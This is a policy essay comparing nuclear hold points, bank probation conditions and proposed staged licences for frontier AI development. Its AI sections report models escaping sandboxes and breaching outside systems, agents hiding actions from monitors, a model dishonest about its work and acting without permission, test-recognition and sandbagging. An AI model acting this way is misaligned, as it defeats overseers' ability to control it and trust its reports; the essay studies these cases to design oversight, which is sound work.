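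Each release covers a good deal of work. According to CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for new reactor facilities*, the foundation release also lets OPG put up the rest of the reactor building and start on the systems inside it. OPG asked for that release on 25 March, CNSC staff completed their assessment two days later, and Ramzi Jammal (2026) gave the Commission's consent on 30 March in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1*. This took only five days because most of the checking comes earlier. CNSC's *Darlington New Nuclear Project* explains that OPG has to complete a set of commitments for each hold point, and CNSC staff have to verify them, before the official can consent.

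Opponents think Canada used the hold points to license a reactor too soon. Theresa McClenaghan, executive director of the Canadian Environmental Law Association (CELA), wrote after the January 2025 hearing that the design was far from complete and that CNSC staff wanted to settle the open questions later, at the hold points. CELA and others objected that this would improperly delegate the Commission's decision to its staff. CELA's *Darlington Nuclear Generating Station New Build* gives an example from the decision, in which OPG still had to add detailed criticality safety information to its safety analysis.

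The objection has some force. The Commission considered submissions from 85 intervenors before it granted the licence, whereas one official released the foundation hold point by letter. If the hardest safety questions come up after the public hearing, the public has less chance to contest the answers. But the Commission must hold another hearing before the reactor can run, and the design should be complete by then.

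In November 2026 OPG announced that the reactor would miss its target date of October 2030 and its budget of C$7.7 billion. It attributed this to unfinished engineering by the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, whose spokesman also cited other causes, including inflation. World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026) also reports that OPG has already procured the pressure vessel. The second hold point only prevents OPG from installing the vessel, so OPG will have a large purchase to justify when it asks for the hold point to be released.

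CNSC can intervene without waiting for a hold point. In July 2025 its staff made a formal request to OPG about injuries to workers on the site, and they closed the matter in November after OPG's response satisfied them (CNSC's *Request pursuant to Subsection 12(2)* (2025)). CNSC also uses hold points for refurbished reactors. World Nuclear News' *Refurbished Bruce unit back on the grid* (2026) reports that Bruce 3, an Ontario reactor that had undergone a major refurbishment, had to pass four hold points before it could reconnect to the grid in June 2026. At Darlington's Unit 4, also refurbished, the fourth hold point came at 35 per cent of full power (CNSC's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4* (2026)).

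France also uses power levels as hold points at Flamanville 3, which the state-owned utility EDF began building in 2007. ASN's commissioning decision of May 2024 let EDF load fuel and begin start-up tests, but EDF needed further agreement for each later step in the table. The reactor first went critical on 3 September 2024. It shut down automatically the next day because, according to EDF, the plant was in an unsuitable configuration. The regulator also found operating errors after start-up, and EDF had to respond to them while the reactor was still under a power limit.

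No safety document could have revealed these errors, because nobody had yet operated the plant. EDF already ran more than 50 reactors, but its staff still made mistakes in a new type of plant. The 25 per cent limit made those mistakes less dangerous. The regulator, which had by then merged with France's radiation safety institute to become ASNR, lifted the next limit, at 80 per cent, more than ten months after lifting the 25 per cent limit. EDF reached full power two days later.

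In all these cases the regulator eventually released every hold point the operator reached. The dates alone don't show whether operators prepared well because they knew the regulator would check, or whether regulators find it hard to refuse.

### Shoreham, where low-power testing left a radioactive plant

The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York. In 1983, with the plant nearly complete, Suffolk County concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the surrounding area after a serious accident. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county, and both refused to take part in emergency planning. This put the full-power licence in serious doubt, but in July 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the company to test the reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power.

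The plant never operated commercially. In 1989 the company agreed with the state to close it, and never used the full-power licence that the NRC granted that April. The reactor had run for the equivalent of about two days at full power, which was enough to make the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive. Dismantling continued until 1994 and cost about $186 million. The plant's new owner also had to pay a Pennsylvania utility to take the fuel.

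The county and the state had warned the NRC that testing would contaminate the plant for nothing if it never ran at full power, and they wanted a separate environmental review of low-power testing. The NRC replied that its review of full-power operation already covered the smaller effects of testing, and that doubts about a full-power licence did not rule out a low-power one. In *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to halt the tests while it considered the case.

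Opponents also objected to running a reactor without an approved evacuation plan. A 1982 rule let the NRC license low-power testing before it had approved emergency plans for the area outside the plant. The NRC reasoned that a reactor at 5 per cent of full power builds up far less radioactive material and gives its operators more time to react if something fails. For similar reasons, it let the company use other generators for Shoreham's low-power tests after the crankshaft of one of the plant's emergency diesel generators broke during a test in 1983.

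The NRC's answer on accidents was reasonable, and the tests caused no serious accident. Its answer on contamination was weaker, because it treated the contamination as a small part of the impact of a working power station, and Shoreham never became one. The NRC partly conceded this point at Seabrook in New Hampshire, whose lead owner filed for bankruptcy in 1988. Before low-power testing there, it required the owners to show that they could pay to dismantle the reactor if they never got a full-power licence.

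The 5 per cent stage was also the wrong test for Shoreham. It could show whether the pumps and control rods worked, but the dispute was about whether people could get off Long Island in time. Running the reactor could not settle that, so the company would have lost little by waiting to load the fuel until the dispute was resolved.

### What makes a hold point work

A hold point should fall at a physical stage, so that everyone can tell whether the licensee has passed it. An inspector can see whether the licensee has poured the concrete, and instruments record when a reactor goes above 25 per cent of full power. A rule that a company must stop "before its operations become high-risk" would lead to disputes over whether they already had. Training an AI model has fewer visible stages, so a regulator would have to define them by measurement.

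The licensee and the regulator also need to agree in advance on the test for release. ONR tells its inspectors to settle the release criteria when they specify a hold point under derived powers. If the criteria are left until the licensee is ready to proceed, each side will know which standard produces the answer it wants. The test has to address whatever is still in doubt about the project, which Shoreham's test did not do.

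The regulator also needs staff who can judge the evidence. CNSC's *Record of Decision* (2025) for Darlington lists more than 40 CNSC staff as participants, including specialists in reactor physics, geoscience and human performance. ONR charges applicants for its work, which helps pay for such staff, but it still has to ration its inspectors' time among projects. A regulator without enough experts will either approve work it doesn't understand or delay projects while it looks for help.

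A project must be able to wait safely at a hold point, and preferably cheaply. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a three-month hold costs about C$96 million once an owner has spent C$7.7 billion, Darlington's original budget, but less than C$10 million when it has spent a tenth of that. Early holds are also physically simpler. A concrete foundation can sit for months while inspectors examine it. A reactor that has been running still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of its full heat just after it shuts down, and although this falls quickly, the operator must keep the fuel cool for as long as the regulator takes to decide.

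## Tying a provisional AI licence to capability milestones

An AI licence needs to stop the developer at capability milestones as well as at visible events, such as the start of a training run or a public release. Capability milestones are measured levels of ability that require a new decision whenever a model reaches them. They are necessary because a model can become dangerous halfway through training, for example by getting better at breaking into computers, and nobody would know without testing for it. The licence still needs holds at events because milestones would not cover the start of a newcomer's first run.

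### Five places to stop

The illustrative sequence below combines stages from several proposals and from OpenAI's practice. No regulator uses a sequence like it for AI.

| Before the developer may | Evidence by then | Harm already possible | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Tests of smaller models, forecasts of the new model's abilities | Little, since the new model does not exist | A secure data centre, a schedule of tests and a way to stop the run |
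| Train past a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) | Tests of that copy, logs of its behaviour | Escape from the training environment, theft of the model | That containment has held, and that the model is below the next milestone or has the safeguards for it |
| Let staff use the model with tools | Tests of the finished model | The same, with a more capable model | Monitoring that notices unauthorised actions and stops them fast |
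| Release it to selected users | Weeks of use by staff | Leaks, damage to the company's systems, misuse by insiders | Safeguards that survive attacks by outside experts |
| Release it to everyone | Reports from selected users | Misuse by those users, or by people who steal their accounts | That it can detect misuse and has fixed what the selected users found |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could introduce the earliest of these holds gradually. Companies would first notify the government of each planned frontier training run. As models became more capable, companies would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Independent testers would examine the model during training, and the regulator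 could withhold permission to release it. If a developer refused oversight, governments could stop it from assembling enough advanced chips for a frontier run.

Mark and Scher discuss approval at similar points, but they would have the developer make its safety case for release before development begins. A newcomer would then have to show that its safeguards will work on a model whose abilities nobody knows yet. Belfield's order is more realistic because the developer initially has to defend only the training run.

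Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. Developers now produce new models faster than that by giving an existing one more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. A hold before the first large run would not cover this later training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI would like the documents to become full safety cases but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

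*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about development as well as deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, attacks on the company's own containment using partly trained models, and alarms that automatically pause a run. The guidelines do not cover staff use or public release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a particular context, so a developer would need a new safety case each time the model moved to a less protected setting.

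A hold during training may be justified even though the public cannot use an unfinished model, because a model can cause harm without a customer using it or a criminal misusing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a hacking test broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* recounts that in September an OpenAI agent, still in training, got onto the internet and reached an outside chatbot. A reactor's builder can test the pumps before any fuel arrives, but testers have to let a model try to hack to find out whether it can, so the safeguards must be in place before the test.

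Staff use exposes other faults. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave some employees a model built for long tasks, then saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. Failures can also do more damage at this stage. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI employees can connect such models to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure.

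OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before work moves to the next stage. A licence would split external deployment into limited and wider release, because limited release produces evidence that laboratory testing cannot. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi argues that even the most skilled team of testers will miss some of what internet users later find.

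### Writing a milestone

A milestone that a regulator could enforce must specify five things: the capability, the test for it, the score that triggers a hold, who runs the test, and the safeguards the developer must have before continuing. Developers' published thresholds are useful mainly for specifying the capability.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. In principle, High therefore corresponds to a licence's later holds, before deployment, and Critical to its earlier holds, during development.

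The Hugging Face breach suggests that protections for training should begin before a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI first assigned that level to GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, which took no part in the breach, so the models that broke in had not been rated Critical. A licence would do better to require strong containment from the High level upwards whenever a model can run code during training or testing.

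OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

Neither condition includes a score. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, and it scored 100 per cent. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In separate trials led by experts, Astra broke through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI weighed these results together and concluded that Astra was Critical. That conclusion looks right, but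 a company that wanted a different one could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

A licence could leave less room for argument. An illustrative version of the milestone might read:

- The ability is finding and exploiting serious software flaws without human help.
- The test uses 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.
- The hold applies if the model exploits three or more of them.
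- An independent body chooses the flaws and runs the test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.
- Before training continues, the developer must cut the model off from the internet and show that its monitoring can stop an attack.

The mark of three includes a margin because 20 flaws are a small sample. Suppose the regulator wants to catch any model that can exploit a quarter of such flaws. That model will exploit five of the 20 on average, but if the flaws are independent, it has a 41 per cent chance of exploiting four or fewer and so avoiding the hold if the mark is five. A mark of three reduces that chance to 9 per cent. But a much weaker model, able to exploit only a tenth of such flaws, then has a 32 per cent chance of triggering the hold, up from 4 per cent. A longer test would reduce both errors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman,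 Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends margins of safety and favours thresholds that are "good, not perfect" over waiting for better data.

Biological and chemical weapons capabilities are harder to test for, since no tester can let a model help build a weapon. Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help for more capable groups in making novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. These findings are compatible, but the difference between them depends on how novel the weapon is and how much the model adds, and Anthropic made that judgement about its own product. Raman and colleagues would measure the added risk against a base case. A tester could compare a group that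 uses the model with a similar group that has only textbooks and a search engine, and the licence would have to specify how large a difference triggers the hold.

The choice of tester matters more for a newcomer, whose own assessments have no track record. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. A probationary licence should give the decision to someone outside the company. The tester also needs more than the public version of a model, which may refuse dangerous requests that it could carry out. Under OpenAI's 2023 draft, as described in the online post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, the company would train the model further to bring out dangerous abilities and then score it with and without safeguards.

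Full testing would be wasteful while a newcomer's model is weak. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, starts with cheap tests of general ability and sets early thresholds below hazardous levels of capability. A licence could follow the same order, so that a small developer pays for specialist testers only if its model crosses an early threshold.

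The hold should begin when the developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached a milestone, because confirming it takes time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI confirmed that it was on 1 September. A rule that waited for confirmation would have allowed training to continue for more than three weeks without the extra safeguards.

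### The voluntary holds of 2026

Developers had promised for years to stop work under certain conditions, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such conditions for halting development and deployment in the policies of three leading companies. In 2026 OpenAI stopped or limited its own work several times, which is the closest thing to a trial of hold points in AI.

| What OpenAI held | Why | How the hold ended |
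|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra might be Critical | Work resumed in stages under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | The same | The run restarted under new security requirements |
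| Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days from 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Work resumed on 1 October with no internet access during training |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting beyond its permission | OpenAI dropped the release but plans to reuse the base model |

These episodes show that a large developer can stop. An AI developer can save a checkpoint and continue from it later, whereas a reactor needs cooling while its owner waits. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control system that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. Continuous monitoring takes more resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the model use it monitors.

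While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI also trained smaller models to check their behaviour and the new safeguards. A regulator could let a newcomer do the same, so that it can gather evidence during a hold instead of only writing documents. Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the internet, and the company repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no trivial way to escape while also hiding their activity from its monitors. This was a good test for ending the hold because it addressed the fault that had led to the hold.

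But OpenAI chose the test, carried it out and judged the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed. The day before the announcement, two groups of outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A nuclear regulator in the same position would have inspected the repairs before releasing the hold.

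The government had little part in this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August, with Astra already near the Critical level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defined that level. The new version may well be stricter, since the company wanted to add safeguards to training. Under a licence, though, a developer could propose such a change but could not make it alone during a hold.

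OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because safety and commercial interest both favoured it. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also already had a better-behaved model, GPT-6 Astra, on the market. A newcomer that found the same faults in its only model would have to choose between its safety policy and its first revenue.

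According to Axios, Anthropic had earlier committed to pausing the training of powerful models in some circumstances. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that pauses alone may give the lead to a careless one. If the same exception applied to new developers, however, they would almost never have to pause, because they nearly always start behind.

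OpenAI has since made a similar complaint about holding back alone. On 30 November it proposed that developers agree on shared limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the plan, the proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. A licence could set both for every developer under the same regulator, although it would not cover foreign rivals.

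### Where a model differs from a reactor

A model's capability can change after testing, whereas a reactor held at 25 per cent of full power stays there until its operators raise the power. Testers also have to infer a model's capability from its performance on a sample of tasks.

Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. Once Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the test could not show any further improvement. METR has a similar problem with long tasks. It measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could say with confidence whether a model had reached a 40-hour milestone. The regulator would have to renew its tests regularly and treat a score near the maximum as a reason for a hold, since the model's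 true ability may be much higher.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests that imitated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. The improvement is encouraging, but a model that had learned to spot honeypots would also score zero, so the regulator would need evidence about what the model thought it was doing.

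Some of that evidence comes from the reasoning many models write out before they act. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels at which this blocks further work. OpenAI also advises against letting automatic graders see the reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could also defeat a milestone by keeping a dangerous model's score low. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging as a subject for research but did not give it the High and Critical levels that apply to cybersecurity.

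### How far apart the checks can be

In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. If this trend continues, the length grows by a factor of 2<sup>m/4</sup> between checks that are *m* months apart.

| Time between checks | Growth factor | A model that manages 16-hour tasks becomes one that manages |
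|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 128-hour tasks |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 45-hour tasks |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 27-hour tasks |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 19-hour tasks |

With yearly checks, a model could go from doing two days' work to doing more than three weeks' work between checks. Quarterly checks are much safer for an established developer that progresses at the trend rate, but a newcomer that is catching up can progress far faster. Applicant A plans a run of about 87 days, so it could go from having no frontier model to having one between two quarterly checks.

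Tying checks to computing power would solve this. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute. If a doubling rule counted only raw operations, A's last three checks before the end of its run would fall at about days 11, 22 and 43. The checks spread out because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

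Each doubling of compute is a sensible point for a check. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, which would include at least two checks. The post warns that risk could also change over a threefold increase or less, and that such a change could go undetected at the wider interval Anthropic used at the time. A sudden jump could still occur between doublings, so the developer would also need continuous monitoring between checks.

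A regulator can set the hold below the dangerous level, with a margin that covers the growth it expects between checks. If the dangerous level were 40-hour tasks, the regulator would need to set the hold at about 24 hours with quarterly checks, or 5 hours with yearly checks. Because 24 hours is beyond the range in which METR trusts its results, a regulator using METR's current tasks would have to set the hold at 16 hours or less. An earlier hold also stops more models that would have caused no harm, which is a reason to prefer frequent checks to wide margins.

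Compute is a poor guide to capabilities added after the main training run. Applicant C's modification would add only 2.5 per cent to an original run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it would not trigger a doubling rule, even if C's agents could do far more than the original model. OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would capture gains from better training methods that a count of operations misses. It could still miss C's modification, because software that lets a model run code or control a browser expands what the model can do without improving its text prediction.

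European rules already deal with part of this problem. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies this process mainly to models already available outside the company. A probationary licence would need to impose the same duty during development and require a new test before the change takes effect.

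C's licence could require a new test before its agents can act in a new way, such as running code on outside computers or spending money. The developer should also repeat the tests of honesty and obedience after each round of training. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on such tests than the model it was meant to replace, so a pass for one version is not good evidence that the next will pass.

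## How banking regulators restrict new banks

Banking regulators have licensed thousands of companies with no track record and can count how many later failed, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. From 2000 to 2009, about 130 new banks opened in the United States each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6955* (2026). American regulators call a newly chartered bank "de novo", and de novo conditions are the extra restrictions and supervision they impose on it in its first years.

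### Why a new bank needs closer watching

A new bank usually loses money at first, because it pays for staff and computer systems before it earns enough from loans to cover those costs. Its early loans also look safer than they are, because few borrowers default in the first months. Careless and careful lenders therefore report similar results until their loans have aged.

Depositors do little to distinguish careful new banks from careless ones. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays customers up to $250,000 each if their bank fails, so most of them have no reason to study its accounts. A careless new bank can therefore attract deposits quickly by offering high interest. If it fails, the loss falls on an insurance fund that other banks pay for.

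In August 2009, during a wave of bank failures, the FDIC (2009) listed common problems at young banks that were troubled or had failed. Many had grown fast on deposits that customers could withdraw quickly, and had concentrated their lending without the controls to manage it. Others had strayed from the business plans that regulators had approved, or had ignored the conditions attached to their deposit insurance.

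### The conditions on Erebor Bank

Erebor Bank of Columbus, Ohio, opened on 8 February 2026. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, set it up to serve technology companies and very rich people who use cryptocurrencies. It needed approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, and the FDIC. The conditions below come from the OCC's letter of 15 October 2025, *Application to Charter Erebor Bank, National Association*, and the FDIC's order of 16 December 2025, *Application for Federal Deposit Insurance*.

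| Subject | What Erebor must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | Have at least $276 million | At opening |
| Leverage ratio | Keep Tier 1 capital at 12 per cent of assets or more | First three years |
| Business plan | Give 60 days' notice of any significant change and wait for the OCC's written non-objection | Until the end of the third year |
| Senior people | Get the OCC's non-objection before appointing a director or senior executive | Until the end of the third year |
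| Software | Show that someone independent has validated its core processing system | Before opening |
| Accounts | Have an independent accountant audit them every year | At least the first three years |

Tier 1 capital is mostly money that shareholders have put in, plus past profits and minus past losses. A bank with a ratio of 12 per cent can lose 12 cents on each dollar of assets before its debts exceed what it owns. Under the framework that Erebor chose, an ordinary bank needs 9 per cent to count as well capitalised, so the OCC's 12 per cent requirement is a third higher.

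The ratio also limits how fast a bank can grow, since $276 million supports at most $2.3 billion of assets. Erebor had grown to $4.7 billion of assets by the middle of 2026, which required $564 million of capital, but its owners had put in far more. EconoMonitor's *Erebor Bank* (2026) gives its ratio as 38.81 per cent, against a median of 10.45 per cent for banks of similar size. The 12 per cent condition was therefore not limiting Erebor's growth, although it may later.

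Erebor also has a capital call agreement, which entitles it to demand more money from its backers. It must do so within three business days if its capital falls below certain regulatory levels. The backers thus commit the money while the bank is healthy, when they are more willing to.

The condition on the business plan also covers changes to Erebor's risk limits, including those meant to keep most of its assets easy to sell. Without this, a bank could keep its plan but loosen the limits that made the plan acceptable. The OCC can attach new conditions when it agrees to a change.

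For senior appointments, the OCC checks each person's background and does not promise an answer within 90 days. The condition names the chief information security officer among the posts it covers, but it governs whom the bank appoints and doesn't require the bank to keep every post filled. In a February 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the OCC had let Erebor open after its chief risk officer had apparently left. The FDIC should have known about the departure, because it had required its written approval for any change in proposed management before the bank opened.

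Warren's larger complaint was that the OCC approved a risky business in four months. She cited a fundraising memo that reportedly predicted Luckey's political network would get the charter approved. She also noted that the lawyer who submitted the application became the OCC's chief counsel less than two months later. Her letter asked for documents and did not prove that influence decided the case. But the conditions can't resolve her complaint, because they apply only to a bank the OCC has already approved.

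By November Erebor had lent $1.2 billion and taken more than $7 billion in deposits, according to Realtid's *Entreprenörens nischbank går som tåget*, a Swedish report that draws partly on the Financial Times. The bank lost $10.5 million in the third quarter and expected to become profitable by the end of the year. It has not yet lent most of what it will lend during its probation, so these results are little evidence of its judgement.

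Before any of this, Erebor had to pass something close to a hold point. The OCC's October approval was preliminary, and the bank could not open until examiners had visited and the OCC had given final approval. The preliminary approval would have lapsed if Erebor had not raised its capital within 12 months or opened within 18, and the OCC kept the right to withdraw it. Erebor also had to build systems that could stop every transaction at once if the FDIC had to close it.

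In August 2026 the FDIC adopted a similar two-stage procedure for all new applicants, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Applicants can get a contingent authorisation within 120 days and a final decision within a further 12 months, and examiners visit about 30 days before the planned opening. The new timetable does not relax the criteria.

### Three years, then seven, then three again

In August 2009 the FDIC began treating the banks it supervised as new for seven years instead of three. It explained that banks less than seven years old were failing too often, mostly between their fourth and seventh years, and that several had changed their plans without adequate controls. More than a quarter of the 81 banks that had failed that year had received their charters after 2000, according to American Banker's *New-Bank Probation Extended, Intensified*.

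The change extended three sets of duties. A new bank had to keep a leverage ratio of at least 8 per cent (Goodwin, *FDIC Issues Letter Extending Supervisory Procedures for De Novo FDIC-Supervised Depository Institutions*, 2009) and get consent for material changes of plan. Examiners made a limited visit within six months and a full one within a year, then returned every 12 months, whereas they allowed some established banks 18 months between visits. The FDIC generally exempted new banks whose parent company already met its standards, so a parent's record could substitute for the bank's own.

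In April 2016 the FDIC went back to a three-year period for new banks. *Rescission of Memorandum entitled Deposit Insurance Application Processing and De Novo Institution* (Eberley and Pearce, 2016), a staff memo, gives the reasons. Since 2009 the agency had tightened rules on capital, liquidity and lending for all banks and had improved its supervision of new ones, so the longer period seemed unnecessary. The memo also cites the industry's better health, with 203 banks on the FDIC's problem list in September 2015, down from 884 at the end of 2010. In a speech reported by American Banker, the agency's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, added that applications had fallen "to a trickle".

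In 2009 the FDIC was concerned that a bank in its fifth year was less safe than an old one. A healthier industry means that fewer banks of any age will fail, but it doesn't show that this gap has closed. The stronger rules are a better argument, because they could narrow it. According to the memo, the gap in examiners' ratings was modest in 2009, when about 13 per cent of banks under seven years old had one of the two worst ratings, against about 11 per cent of community banks in general.

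### How failure depends on age

Robert DeYoung, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared banks that opened in the 1980s with small established banks over the same years. The new banks were less likely to fail at first, but more likely to fail after a few years. Later, the two groups' failure rates converged.

Suppose a bank opens with $30 million of capital and makes $40 million of loans in its first year. If a tenth of those loans went bad, it would lose $4 million and easily survive. Instead it loses $2 million a year on running costs for three years, while its assets grow to $300 million, including $250 million of loans. Its capital is now $24 million, or 8 per cent of assets. If a tenth of the loans go bad at this point, just after a three-year probation would have ended, the bank loses $25 million and fails. Its lending is no worse than in the first year, but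 it has less capital to cover losses on more loans.

In 2016 two FDIC economists, Yan Lee and Chiwon Yom, studied the next generation, just over 1,000 banks that opened between 2000 and 2008. By September 2015 about 12.8 per cent had failed, against 4.9 per cent of small established banks. The rest of the new banks got through the worst banking crisis since the 1930s without failing, although some merged with other banks.

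It is harder to say how much of the danger in years four to seven comes from age. A bank that opened in 2004 was about four when the crisis struck, so it could have failed at that age because of the crisis alone. DeYoung partly avoided this problem by comparing young and old banks over the same years. But his new banks also opened before a wave of failures, so neither study shows how similar new banks would have fared in a calm decade.

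The evidence is therefore stronger for watching new banks for more than three years than for setting the period at seven years. A regulator could also tie the end of probation to what the bank has done, because holding a full portfolio of loans through a downturn is stronger evidence that a bank is sound than staying open is.

### Why so few banks opened after 2008

Only three new banks got charters between 2010 and December 2016, according to Meinert (2016), writing for the American Bankers Association. At the earlier rate, about 900 would have. Bankers blamed regulation, and the longer probation was an obvious possible cause.

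In 2014, Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich tested whether regulation explained the fall in new banks after the financial crisis. They estimated how the number of new banks had depended on economic conditions in the past, then used the result to predict how many would have opened after the crisis if regulation had not changed. They estimated that low interest rates and weak demand for banking caused at least 75 per cent of the fall. A new bank earns most of its income from the difference between the interest it charges borrowers and the interest it pays depositors. When rates are near zero, that difference shrinks because loans earn little and the bank can't cut what it pays on deposits much further.

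Roisin McCord and Edward Prescott, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gave regulation more weight, because banks had kept opening through earlier downturns. Interest rates alone also seem unlikely to explain the decline, since the number of new banks stayed far below 130 a year even after the Federal Reserve's main rate passed 5 per cent in 2023.

The seven-year rule itself probably explains little of why new banks became scarce. It covered only state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, and new national banks became scarce too. PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026) reports that the OCC received just 48 charter applications in the 14 years from 2011 to 2024. The OCC then received 40 in the 18 months before August 2026, roughly eight times the earlier rate, even though it still imposed three-year conditions like those Erebor accepted.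 The increase may have come from a friendlier agency, from demand for charters among companies that issue stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), or from both.

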